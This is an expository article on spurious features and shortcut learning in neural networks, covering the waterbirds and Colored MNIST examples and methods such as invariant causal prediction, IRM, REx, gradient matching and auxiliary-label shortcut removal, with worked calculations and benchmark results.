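# Domain generalisation and shortcut removal as remedies for spurious feature learning in neural networks

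## Spurious features, domains and causal models

Domain generalisation and shortcut removal are two families of methods for training neural networks that keep working when conditions change. Networks can fail in new conditions because they learn to predict a label, such as the species in a photograph or the disease in an X-ray, from whatever features accompany it in the training data, and some of those features do not accompany it elsewhere. Domain generalisation methods compare training data from several sources and look for what stays the same across them. Shortcut removal methods start with a feature that someone has already identified as unreliable, and use labels for that feature to train a network not to rely on it. A rival view is that ordinary training works as well as either if the data are balanced.

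### A bird and its background

The usual example of a spurious feature is the background in a set of edited bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

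The researchers trained a standard image network on this set by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the normal way to train a network. ERM chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. The network reached 97.3% accuracy on new images mixed in the same proportions as the training set. Label and background together divide the images into four groups, and the network's accuracy on the worst of these, the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The network classified every training image correctly, so the training loss gave no sign of a problem.

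A spurious feature is an input feature whose association with the label changes across the conditions in which people will use the model. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a network can easily represent and uses in place of the intended features. In statistics, "spurious" has an older meaning that covers any correlation that is not causal, but stability is what matters for the methods discussed here. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so a predictor could safely use it.

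A domain, or environment, is a setting, such as one hospital, that generates data with its own probability distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital from shortcuts, such as a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

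In domain generalisation, the learner has training data from several domains but none from the test domain. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes ERM in this setting as pooling the examples from all the training domains, ignoring which domain each came from, and minimising the average loss.

### Why networks use shortcuts they do not need

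Sometimes a shortcut carries information the intended features lack. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink.

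In the bird photographs, by contrast, the bird alone determines the label, so a predictor that uses only the bird could match or beat any other on the training distribution. But other predictors can be about as accurate there. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. If the procedure selects only for that accuracy, which of them it returns is arbitrary. The team tested this by retraining the same models with changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed. Ordinary test accuracy stayed about the same, but accuracy on specially designed stress tests varied between the retrained copies, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

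Training tends to favour features that are easy to represent, even when other features predict the label equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the task. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position varied freely. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained used the digit alone, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. Larger models, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles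 made no difference. The 2026 paper treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features, and with this method it does find networks that use the photograph, so the preference for the digit is strong but not absolute.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that such experiments tend to mix. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two hidden features, fixed the predictivity of the intended one at 90%, and amplified the other, less predictive one in the input. With enough amplification, networks preferred the less predictive feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and depth made it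 worse. In a version with images, a standard network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. This plausibly explains why backgrounds do so much damage, since they fill most of the picture. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measured the prominence of a spurious feature in coloured handwritten digits, where colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases. The difference between the two colours accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the raw pixels.

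Nagarajan and colleagues asked why ERM fails even when the intended feature is fully predictive and as simple as the shortcut. They found two causes, proved them for linear classifiers, and then checked them in neural networks.

One cause of spurious feature learning is geometric. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and separating more examples by their intended features takes larger weights. A classifier that separates the majority by background needs the intended features only for the few exceptions, so it can separate the classes with smaller weights overall.

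The other cause is statistical. Early in training the loss is about equal on every example, so the first updates weight all examples about equally. If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, the first step moves its weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 0.5. Later updates can undo this, but the gradients shrink as the fit improves, and the background's share of the output falls only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate the effect, the researchers took a balanced dataset and duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, but the networks came to depend more on the shortcut.

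Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The cost of a model is the number of bits L needed to describe it, plus N·D, where N is the number of training examples and D the excess bits per label that its errors cost. A shape-based model with a longer description but better predictions beats a background-based one once

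N > (L_shape − L_background) / (D_background − D_shape).

For instance, if the shape model takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per image, the switch comes at 20,000 images. The formula also explains why more data alone does not solve the problem. The denominator has to be positive, meaning that shape must predict better than background within the training data. With still more data, the same logic favours complicated cues that reveal which environment an image came from, and these cues fail in a new environment. In tests on modified handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features as predicted. Geirhos and colleagues had already observed that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

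### A language model that picked the wrong tool

Shortcuts also occur outside image classifiers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, a language model that can search the web or run Python code while it works on a question. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from search and 500 mathematics problems that benefit from code. In each run they added one irrelevant cue to every question in one half of the data, such as a made-up source line naming a web index in the factual half. They then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched.

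The agent searched on 40.1% of a set of school-level problems when the source line was present and on 0.9% when it was absent. On harder problems the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. For an agent trained without any cue, the rates differed by less than two points on either set. Accuracy on the school-level problems was nearly the same with the cue (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking only the answers would not have revealed the difference in searching.

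Adding cues that suggested code to the mathematics half had no comparable effect. Over training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on mathematics. From this, Yang and colleagues infer that the agent links a cue to a tool only once it uses that tool well, which is reasonable but rests on a comparison of just two tools. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual half raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. So did the strength of the correlation. For a cue about answer format, the effect on the harder problems was 21.7 points when the cue always went with the factual questions, about 12 points at 80% or 90%, and zero at 70%. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. Penalising every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect.

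### Causal models

Much of the literature on remedies uses the language of causal models, because that language makes it possible to state which parts of a situation change and which stay fixed. A structural causal model consists of variables, a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and one assignment per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and Uᵢ for a noise term that covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. The mechanism for Xᵢ is the function fᵢ, or the conditional distribution P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ) that fᵢ and the noise together produce. An intervention changes one or more of the assignments. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, while a soft one alters the function or the noise.

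*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, since it reflects the physics. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature may differ more, because it depends on where people built the stations. The general principle is that causal mechanisms are independent modules, so changing one does not change the others.

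In causal prediction the input causes the label, while in anti-causal prediction the label causes the input, as when a disease alters an X-ray. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwriting, where someone's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The mechanism is then P(X | Y), the distribution of images given the label, but a classifier estimates P(Y | X), which can change with the label frequencies even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds have a shape that looks like a waterbird's. If the two kinds are equally common, a bird with that shape is a waterbird with probability 80%. If waterbirds fall to a tenth of all birds, Bayes' rule gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) argues that most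 machine-learning tasks are anti-causal.

The graph for the bird problem comes from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. It has four variables. Y is the label (the kind of bird) and V is the shortcut variable (the kind of background). Both have arrows leading to the image X, but the arrow from Y passes through an intermediate variable X*, the part of the image that the bird determines:

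Y → X* → X ← V

A dashed two-headed arrow between Y and V shows that they are correlated although neither causes the other. Swapping the background, for example, would not change the species. The correlation comes from an unobserved common cause, or confounder, such as the place where the photographer worked. Makar and colleagues assume that some unknown function recovers X* exactly from X. They also assume that V has a label, called the auxiliary label, in the training data but not when the model is used. Finally, they assume that every combination of Y and V that could arise if the two were independent occurs in training. This last condition can fail. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a spurious correlation may be perfect, in which case no training example contradicts the shortcut.

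The graph also states which shifts are at issue. The distribution of all the variables factors as

P(Y) · P(V | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, V)

and only P(V | Y), the link between background and bird, changes from one setting to another. A predictor that depends on X* alone has the same expected loss in all these settings, because the joint distribution of X* and Y does not contain the factor that changes.

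### A worked example

Suppose Y and V each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and agree in 90% of training cases, the rate Makar and colleagues used in one of their bird experiments. Suppose also that they agree in only 10% of cases when the model is used.

| Bird (Y) | Background (V) | Share in training | Share after the shift | Prediction "Y = V" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 5% | right |
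| 0 | 0 | 45% | 5% | right |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 45% | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 45% | wrong |

A predictor that uses only the background is right in 45% + 45% = 90% of training cases and in 5% + 5% = 10% of cases after the shift. Its accuracy always equals the rate at which background and label agree. Its worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after the shift, despite its high average accuracy in training.

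How much should the best predictor on the training data use the background? Given Y, the background and X* are independent in this graph, so their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds:

log [P(Y=1 | X*, V) / P(Y=0 | X*, V)] = log [P(X* | Y=1) / P(X* | Y=0)] + log [P(V | Y=1) / P(V | Y=0)]

At 90% agreement the background term is plus or minus log 9, about 2.2. If the bird's shape indicates the correct label 80% of the time, its term is plus or minus log 4, about 1.4, so the background determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. The best predictor on the training distribution therefore follows the background and scores 10% after the shift, whereas a predictor based on shape would still score 80%. If the shape is right 95% of the time, its term is plus or minus log 19, about 2.9, and the best predictor follows the shape, although its confidence still varies with the background.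 If the shape fully determines the label, the background adds no information, and any use of it comes from the training tendencies described above. Weighting the four rows of the table equally, which is one ingredient of shortcut removal, would reduce the background term to zero.

### Three separate goals

Papers in this area often conflate three aims. The most practical is a predictor that stays accurate under shift, which makes sense only relative to a stated range of shifts. If the background always agreed with the bird in 85% to 95% of images, users would have no reason to give it up for a shape cue that is right 80% of the time. Constant accuracy is not enough either, because a predictor that labels every image "waterbird" is right half the time at any level of agreement. Makar and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate of the risk-invariant predictors, those whose expected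 loss is the same in every distribution of a specified family.

Finding the features that the predictor should use is a different aim. In the example, it means finding X*, or the function that extracts X* from the image. Accuracy tests give only indirect evidence of whether a network uses X*, because a network that stays accurate when the background changes may be using the beak, the feet or the outline, or another shortcut that the test did not change.

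The most ambitious aim is to recover the mechanism that generated the data. For the birds, this means P(X* | Y), which describes how species gives rise to appearance, and P(X | X*, V), which describes how appearance and background combine into a picture. A classifier instead predicts the species from the picture. Even a classifier that ignored the background would estimate P(Y | X*), which shifts with the proportion of waterbirds and is not a mechanism in the sense of Schölkopf and colleagues. A model of the mechanism could also be used to answer questions that a classifier cannot, such as how a given photograph would have looked with a forest behind the bird. Researchers disagree about whether training a predictor to ignore shortcuts helps to recover such a model.

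## The case for learning what stays the same across domains

The argument for domain generalisation starts from the independence of causal mechanisms. If these mechanisms are independent, the relation between a label and its causes should stay the same in a new hospital or country, while relations that depend on whatever changed may not. A researcher with data from several domains can look for relations that hold in all of them and treat those as candidates for the causal ones, without knowing in advance what the shortcut is.

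Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Green predicts "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link differs, which is evidence that the link is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs, as is common practice, destroys that evidence. The makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, lost the same kind of evidence when they mixed digits from different groups of writers evenly across the training and test sets.

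### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume that some set S* of the measured variables satisfies, in every domain e,

Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S*, εᵉ)

with the same function g and the same distribution of the noise ε, which is independent of the variables in S*. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way. The direct causes of Y meet this condition as long as no intervention acts on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The researcher does not have to know which variables the interventions changed.

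ICP tests, for every subset of the variables, whether the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in all domains. A fast version fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each domain. ICP then returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes the test.

Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with each step adding noise of variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second.

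| Subset | First domain | Second domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Reject |
| X₁ | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | Accept |
| X₂ | Coefficient 2/3 | Coefficient 5/6 | Reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | Coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | The same | Accept |

Only X₁ appears in both accepted subsets, so ICP returns X₁. The last row shows why ICP needs the intersection. X₂ is an effect of Y, but Y generates X₂ in the same way in both domains, so X₁ and X₂ together predict Y equally well in both, and better than X₁ does alone. A relation can therefore be stable across the training domains without being causal. A third domain with different noise in X₂ would rule the pair out.

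If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α ICP returns no variable outside S*, because the intersection lies inside S* whenever the test accepts S* itself. ICP may still miss direct causes. With data from a single domain, the empty subset always satisfies the condition, so ICP identifies no causes. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that separate interventions on every variable except Y are enough to identify all the direct causes.

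### From measured variables to pixels

ICP does not carry over to images. Twenty variables have about a million subsets to test, and even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest screening out most of the variables first, but images pose a more basic problem than the number of subsets. A pixel is not a cause of anything in particular, because the animal and the background fall on different pixels in each photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the causal relationships are between the real-world things the camera captures. A method for images therefore has to construct the stable variables from the pixels as well as select them.

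Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, state the goal as a causal model. Each image comes from hidden core factors, such as the animal's shape, and hidden non-core factors, such as the background. The label depends only on the core factors. The joint distribution of core and non-core factors changes between domains, but the mechanisms that produce the image and the label stay fixed. They prove that a predictor that ignores the non-core factors and has the lowest possible training loss is also optimal in any new domain whose core factors all occurred in training. In their causal graph, the arrow runs from the core factors to the label, the reverse of the arrow in Makar and colleagues' bird graph. This direction fits labels that people assign by looking at a picture better than labels that come from a biopsy, for example.

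The theorem describes the predictor to aim for but does not provide a way to find it without observing the factors. The main training objectives try to do so with a penalty. They split the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top, and they minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · (some difference between domains)

where Rₑ, the risk, is the expected loss in domain e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ in which difference they penalise, and so in which spurious features they remove.

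### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to make these differences easy to see. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a perfect digit classifier would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red for label 1 or green for label 0, with the colours matching the noisy labels at a rate that depends on the domain.

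| Domain | Accuracy using colour alone | Accuracy using shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 80% | 75% |
| Second training domain | 90% | 75% |
| Test domain | 10% | 75% |

The design depends on label noise, because without it shape alone would determine the label, as the bird does in the bird photographs. The noise makes colour the better predictor in both training domains. On the log-odds scale of the earlier worked example, shape shifts the prediction by log 3 (about 1.1) in either direction, while colour shifts it by log 4 (1.4) in the first domain and log 9 (2.2) in the second, so colour decides the prediction whenever the two disagree. ERM follows colour here because doing so minimises the average training loss.

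### Matching the distribution of features

The oldest family of penalties makes the features look the same in every domain. The penalty is a distance between P_d(Φ(X)) and Pₑ(Φ(X)), the distributions of the features in domains d and e. In adversarial training, a second network learns to guess the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that make the guess fail. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalises the squared difference between the covariance matrices of the features, ‖C_d − Cₑ‖². Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k and compares similarity within domains with similarity between them:

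MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)]

where z and z′ are the features of random examples from one domain, and u and u′ those of examples from the other.

Such penalties remove features that are more common in one domain than in another. They would probably remove the metal token that identified a hospital in the pneumonia scans, since it would appear often in one hospital's scans and rarely in another's. They don't remove colour in Colored MNIST, because about half the digits are red in every domain. A representation that contains only the colour therefore has the same distribution everywhere and incurs no penalty. It also predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training examples, more than shape does.

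Conditional matching compares the features across domains separately for each label. It removes colour, because red digits make up 80% of the images labelled 1 in the first domain and 90% in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own method. They add that it would fail if the mix of digits differed between domains, for example if one had more 3s and fewer 0s, because the shape features would then differ too.

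Matching feature distributions without regard to the label has a more obvious weakness. Suppose class 1 makes up half the examples in one domain and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. A classifier that labels the first domain correctly assigns half its examples to class 1, so it also assigns half of the second domain to class 1 and gets at least 40% of it wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the highest possible accuracy at 20%, but it should be 60%.) ERM could do well in both domains if the features clearly identify the class.

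### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, compares the relation between features and label instead of the features themselves. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain at once:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every training domain e, w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄

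This is a two-level problem, because checking the condition for a given Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each domain. For the usual losses, the condition requires the expected label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in all domains. Colour fails this test because a red digit has label 1 with probability 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, while shape passes because it predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both. A representation that carries no information about the input passes too when the classes are equally common in every domain, so the objective also includes the ordinary risk.

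The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole network and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If the gradient is zero in a domain, making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss there. A network that uses colour cannot have a zero gradient in both domains, because the right confidence is 1.4 in one and 2.2 in the other. ERM's compromise of about 1.7 is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second.

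The penalty on that compromise is small. With logarithmic loss, the squared gradient is about 0.0075 in each domain, while switching from colour to shape raises the average loss from 0.42 to 0.56. A network that uses only shape therefore has a lower total loss, including the penalty, than one that uses only colour once λ exceeds about 20. λ determines which feature the network learns, and there is no reason to choose a high value based on the training loss.

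IRM also allows the variance of the noise in Y to differ between domains, which ICP does not. In another example from the same paper, X₁ again causes Y and Y causes X₂, but the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both domains, so IRM can keep X₁, but ICP would reject it because the errors have different variances. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, which violates the IRM condition. Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that, with enough sufficiently varied training domains, a predictor that meets the condition in training meets it in every domain. Later proofs showed how IRM can fail outside such settings.

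### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), compares only the risks. Its simpler form, V-REx, adds the variance of the risk across the m training domains to the total:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m)

A network that uses colour misclassifies 20% of cases in one training domain and 10% in the other, while a network that uses shape misclassifies 25% in both. With a large β, V-REx favours the shape network because its risk is equal across the two domains, even though that risk is higher than the colour network's in both, especially in the easier one.

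The word "extrapolation" refers to a second form, MM-REx. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a method for guarding against the worst case, minimises the largest risk over all mixtures of the training domains. MM-REx allows some of the mixture weights to be negative, which extends the range beyond the training domains:

minimise (1 − mλ_min) · maxₑ Rₑ + λ_min · Σₑ Rₑ, with λ_min below zero

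Colored MNIST illustrates the effect of negative weights. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples in the first training domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, the test distribution is eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second, and the risks of any fixed predictor combine in the same way. A predictor that uses only colour therefore has a test error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, while one that uses only shape has a test error of 8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25%. These weights turn a small difference in risk between the training domains into a very large change in the test domain, which only a predictor with equal training risks avoids.

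Ordinary mixtures of the two training domains do not help, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, therefore recommends worst-group objectives when the training domains are subpopulations whose proportions may change, and invariance objectives when they are interventions that change the spurious correlations.

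### What the early experiments found

The REx paper compared these methods on Colored MNIST, using the network settings of Arjovsky and colleagues. The table gives average accuracies over repeated runs.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Lowest worst-domain risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
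| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM and both forms of REx come within nine percentage points of the best possible accuracy, and within seven of a network trained without colour. These results were strong evidence in 2019 and 2020 that penalising differences between domains can remove a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

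The REx paper notes in its own table that the researchers tuned the settings for IRM and REx on the test domain. This is a serious flaw in the evidence, because no one can do that when the test domain is truly unknown. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) lists IRM's results from DomainBed, a benchmark suite. DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn and chooses settings using data from the other two. IRM scored 72.5% and 73.3% when the held-out domain was one of the original training domains, but 10.2% when it was the one with reversed colours. In that last case, the images used to choose settings were coloured the same way as the training images, so they favoured settings that let the network use colour. The two higher scores are also less impressive than they look, because the training data then included the reversed domain, which made colour nearly useless in the pooled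 data even for ERM.

The experiments also depend on colour agreeing with the label at different rates in the two training domains, a difference the designers built in. If the rate were 85% in both, conditional matching, IRM and REx would not penalise colour, and the network would keep using it.

IRM and REx have different weaknesses. REx does badly when some domains are noisier than others, because no predictor can then have low and equal risks everywhere. In the example with variances of 10 and 20, the correct predictor has twice the risk in the second domain, so V-REx penalises it. REx has the advantage under covariate shift, when the frequency of the inputs also changes between domains. The researchers tested this with versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour differed between the training domains. They tried 340 random settings for each method at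 each level of imbalance. At some of the more severe levels, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of imbalance, which was better than IRM but still a failure with most settings.

### Agreement of gradients

Another family of methods intervenes earlier, during training. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) motivate this approach with the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one book, red arrows show the solutions, and in the other, a previous owner has written them in by hand. A learner could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other, without learning any chess. Ordinary training allows such shortcuts because it averages the gradients from all examples, so a pattern that helps in only one book still changes the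 weights.

Their remedy, the AND-mask, updates a weight only if the domains agree on the direction. With d domains, the mask for weight j is

mⱼ = 1 if |Σₑ sign(∂Rₑ/∂θⱼ)| ≥ τd, and 0 otherwise

and the optimiser multiplies each component of the average gradient by its mask. With ten domains and τ = 0.8, for instance, at least nine must agree. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that if the gradients are pure noise, the expected squared size of the masked update shrinks exponentially as the number of domains grows, whereas that of the ordinary update shrinks only in proportion to 1/d.

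The AND-mask is well suited to shortcuts that work in only some domains, like the arrows, or that reverse between domains. It is less suited to Colored MNIST, where colour helps in both training domains. Consider a classifier with a single weight c on colour, coded as +1 or −1. Its gradient is s(c) − q, where s(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) is the predicted probability and q is the rate at which colour and label agree. Training increases c in both domains until it reaches log 4, about 1.4, after which the two gradients have opposite signs. The mask would stop c there, but 1.4 is still more than the 1.1 that shape warrants, so colour would still decide the prediction.

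Penalising the size of the difference between the gradients works better in this case. The two gradients, s(c) − 0.8 and s(c) − 0.9, differ by 0.1 whatever the value of c, so the network can avoid the penalty only if it stops passing colour to the classifier. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists several methods of this kind, which reduce the differences between the domains' gradients, reduce their variance, or increase their inner products. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe two practical problems with these methods: the updates can swing between domains, and differentiating a penalty that already contains gradients requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

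### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tended to combine these penalties. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, show that several of them are closely related. For a network whose last layer is a linear classifier, the first derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer depend on the average features, and the second derivatives, collected in the Hessian matrix H, depend on products of pairs of features. Matching Hessians is therefore roughly what CORAL does when it matches covariances, while IRMv1 pushes the first derivatives towards zero in every domain. Their own objective, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), matches both across K domains:

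minimise (1/K) Σₑ [ Rₑ + α‖∇Rₑ − ∇R̄‖² + β‖Hₑ − H̄‖² ]

where ∇R̄ and H̄ are averages over the domains. Explicit formulas for the derivatives of the last layer avoid the extra passes through the network that earlier methods needed.

On the bird photographs, CMA's worst-group accuracy was 86.2% and ERM's was 84.6%. Both figures are far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM, largely because Chen and colleagues took features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, processed them to make a stable classifier possible, and trained only a linear classifier on them. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, CMA averaged 62.5% over the three held-out domains, while ERM averaged 54.5%. If CMA's accuracy on the two easier domains was about 73%, as IRM's was, then its accuracy with the colours reversed was only about 42%. Even this result came from choosing settings using data from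 the test domain.

The theory behind CMA does not cover the extrapolation that motivated IRM and REx either. Chen and colleagues bound the error in a new domain by the differences between the derivatives in the training domains, but they assume that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. This assumption fails, for example, when the training domains have 80% and 90% colour agreement and the new one has 10%.

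Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, treat the training domains as random draws from a larger population of domains. They show that the extra risk from having only K of them is approximately

(1/2K) · tr(H̄⁻¹Σ) + (σ²/2) · tr(H̄)

where Σ measures how much the gradients vary between domains, H̄ is the average curvature of the loss, σ is the size of small random disturbances to the weights, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is large when domains disagree, and the second when the loss rises steeply around the solution. Neither limits the other, so an algorithm that reduces only one may leave the other large.

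Their method, SAGE, addresses both. It computes the average cosine similarity S between the domains' gradients, which is 1 when they all point the same way, and adds random noise of size γ(1 − S) to each update, where γ is a constant. The noise makes it harder for training to settle where the domains conflict. To favour flat regions, SAGE also evaluates the gradient at a slightly shifted set of weights. It scored higher than ERM on average across five image benchmarks, but Ballas and Diou say the formula only motivates the method, and they have not proved that either component reduces the term it targets.

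*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes looking for relations that hold within groups of domains rather than across all of them, on the grounds that aligning every domain can remove useful features along with spurious ones. In its test case, Rotated-Colored MNIST, the domains differ in how often colour agrees with the label and in the angle of the digits, which changes in steps of 45 degrees. Adding domains gives a method more evidence that colour is unreliable, but it also makes the shapes look less alike, so a penalty that forces all the domains to match may start to remove information about shape.

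## The case for removing a shortcut that has been identified and labelled

Domain generalisation can remove a shortcut that nobody has named, but only if the shortcut's link to the label differs between the training domains. People often know which shortcut to worry about and have a record of it. Hospitals record each patient's sex, and photographers may note where they took a picture. Makar and colleagues showed how to use such records as auxiliary labels to remove a shortcut with data from a single domain.

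Makar and colleagues combine two tools that other researchers had used separately. Their method gives extra weight to training images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and penalises the network if its internal features are distributed differently on different backgrounds. They argue that the two tools work particularly well together.

### What the method assumes

The method relies on the causal graph introduced earlier for the bird photographs, Y → X* → X ← V, and on its assumptions. The bird Y and the background V are both binary.

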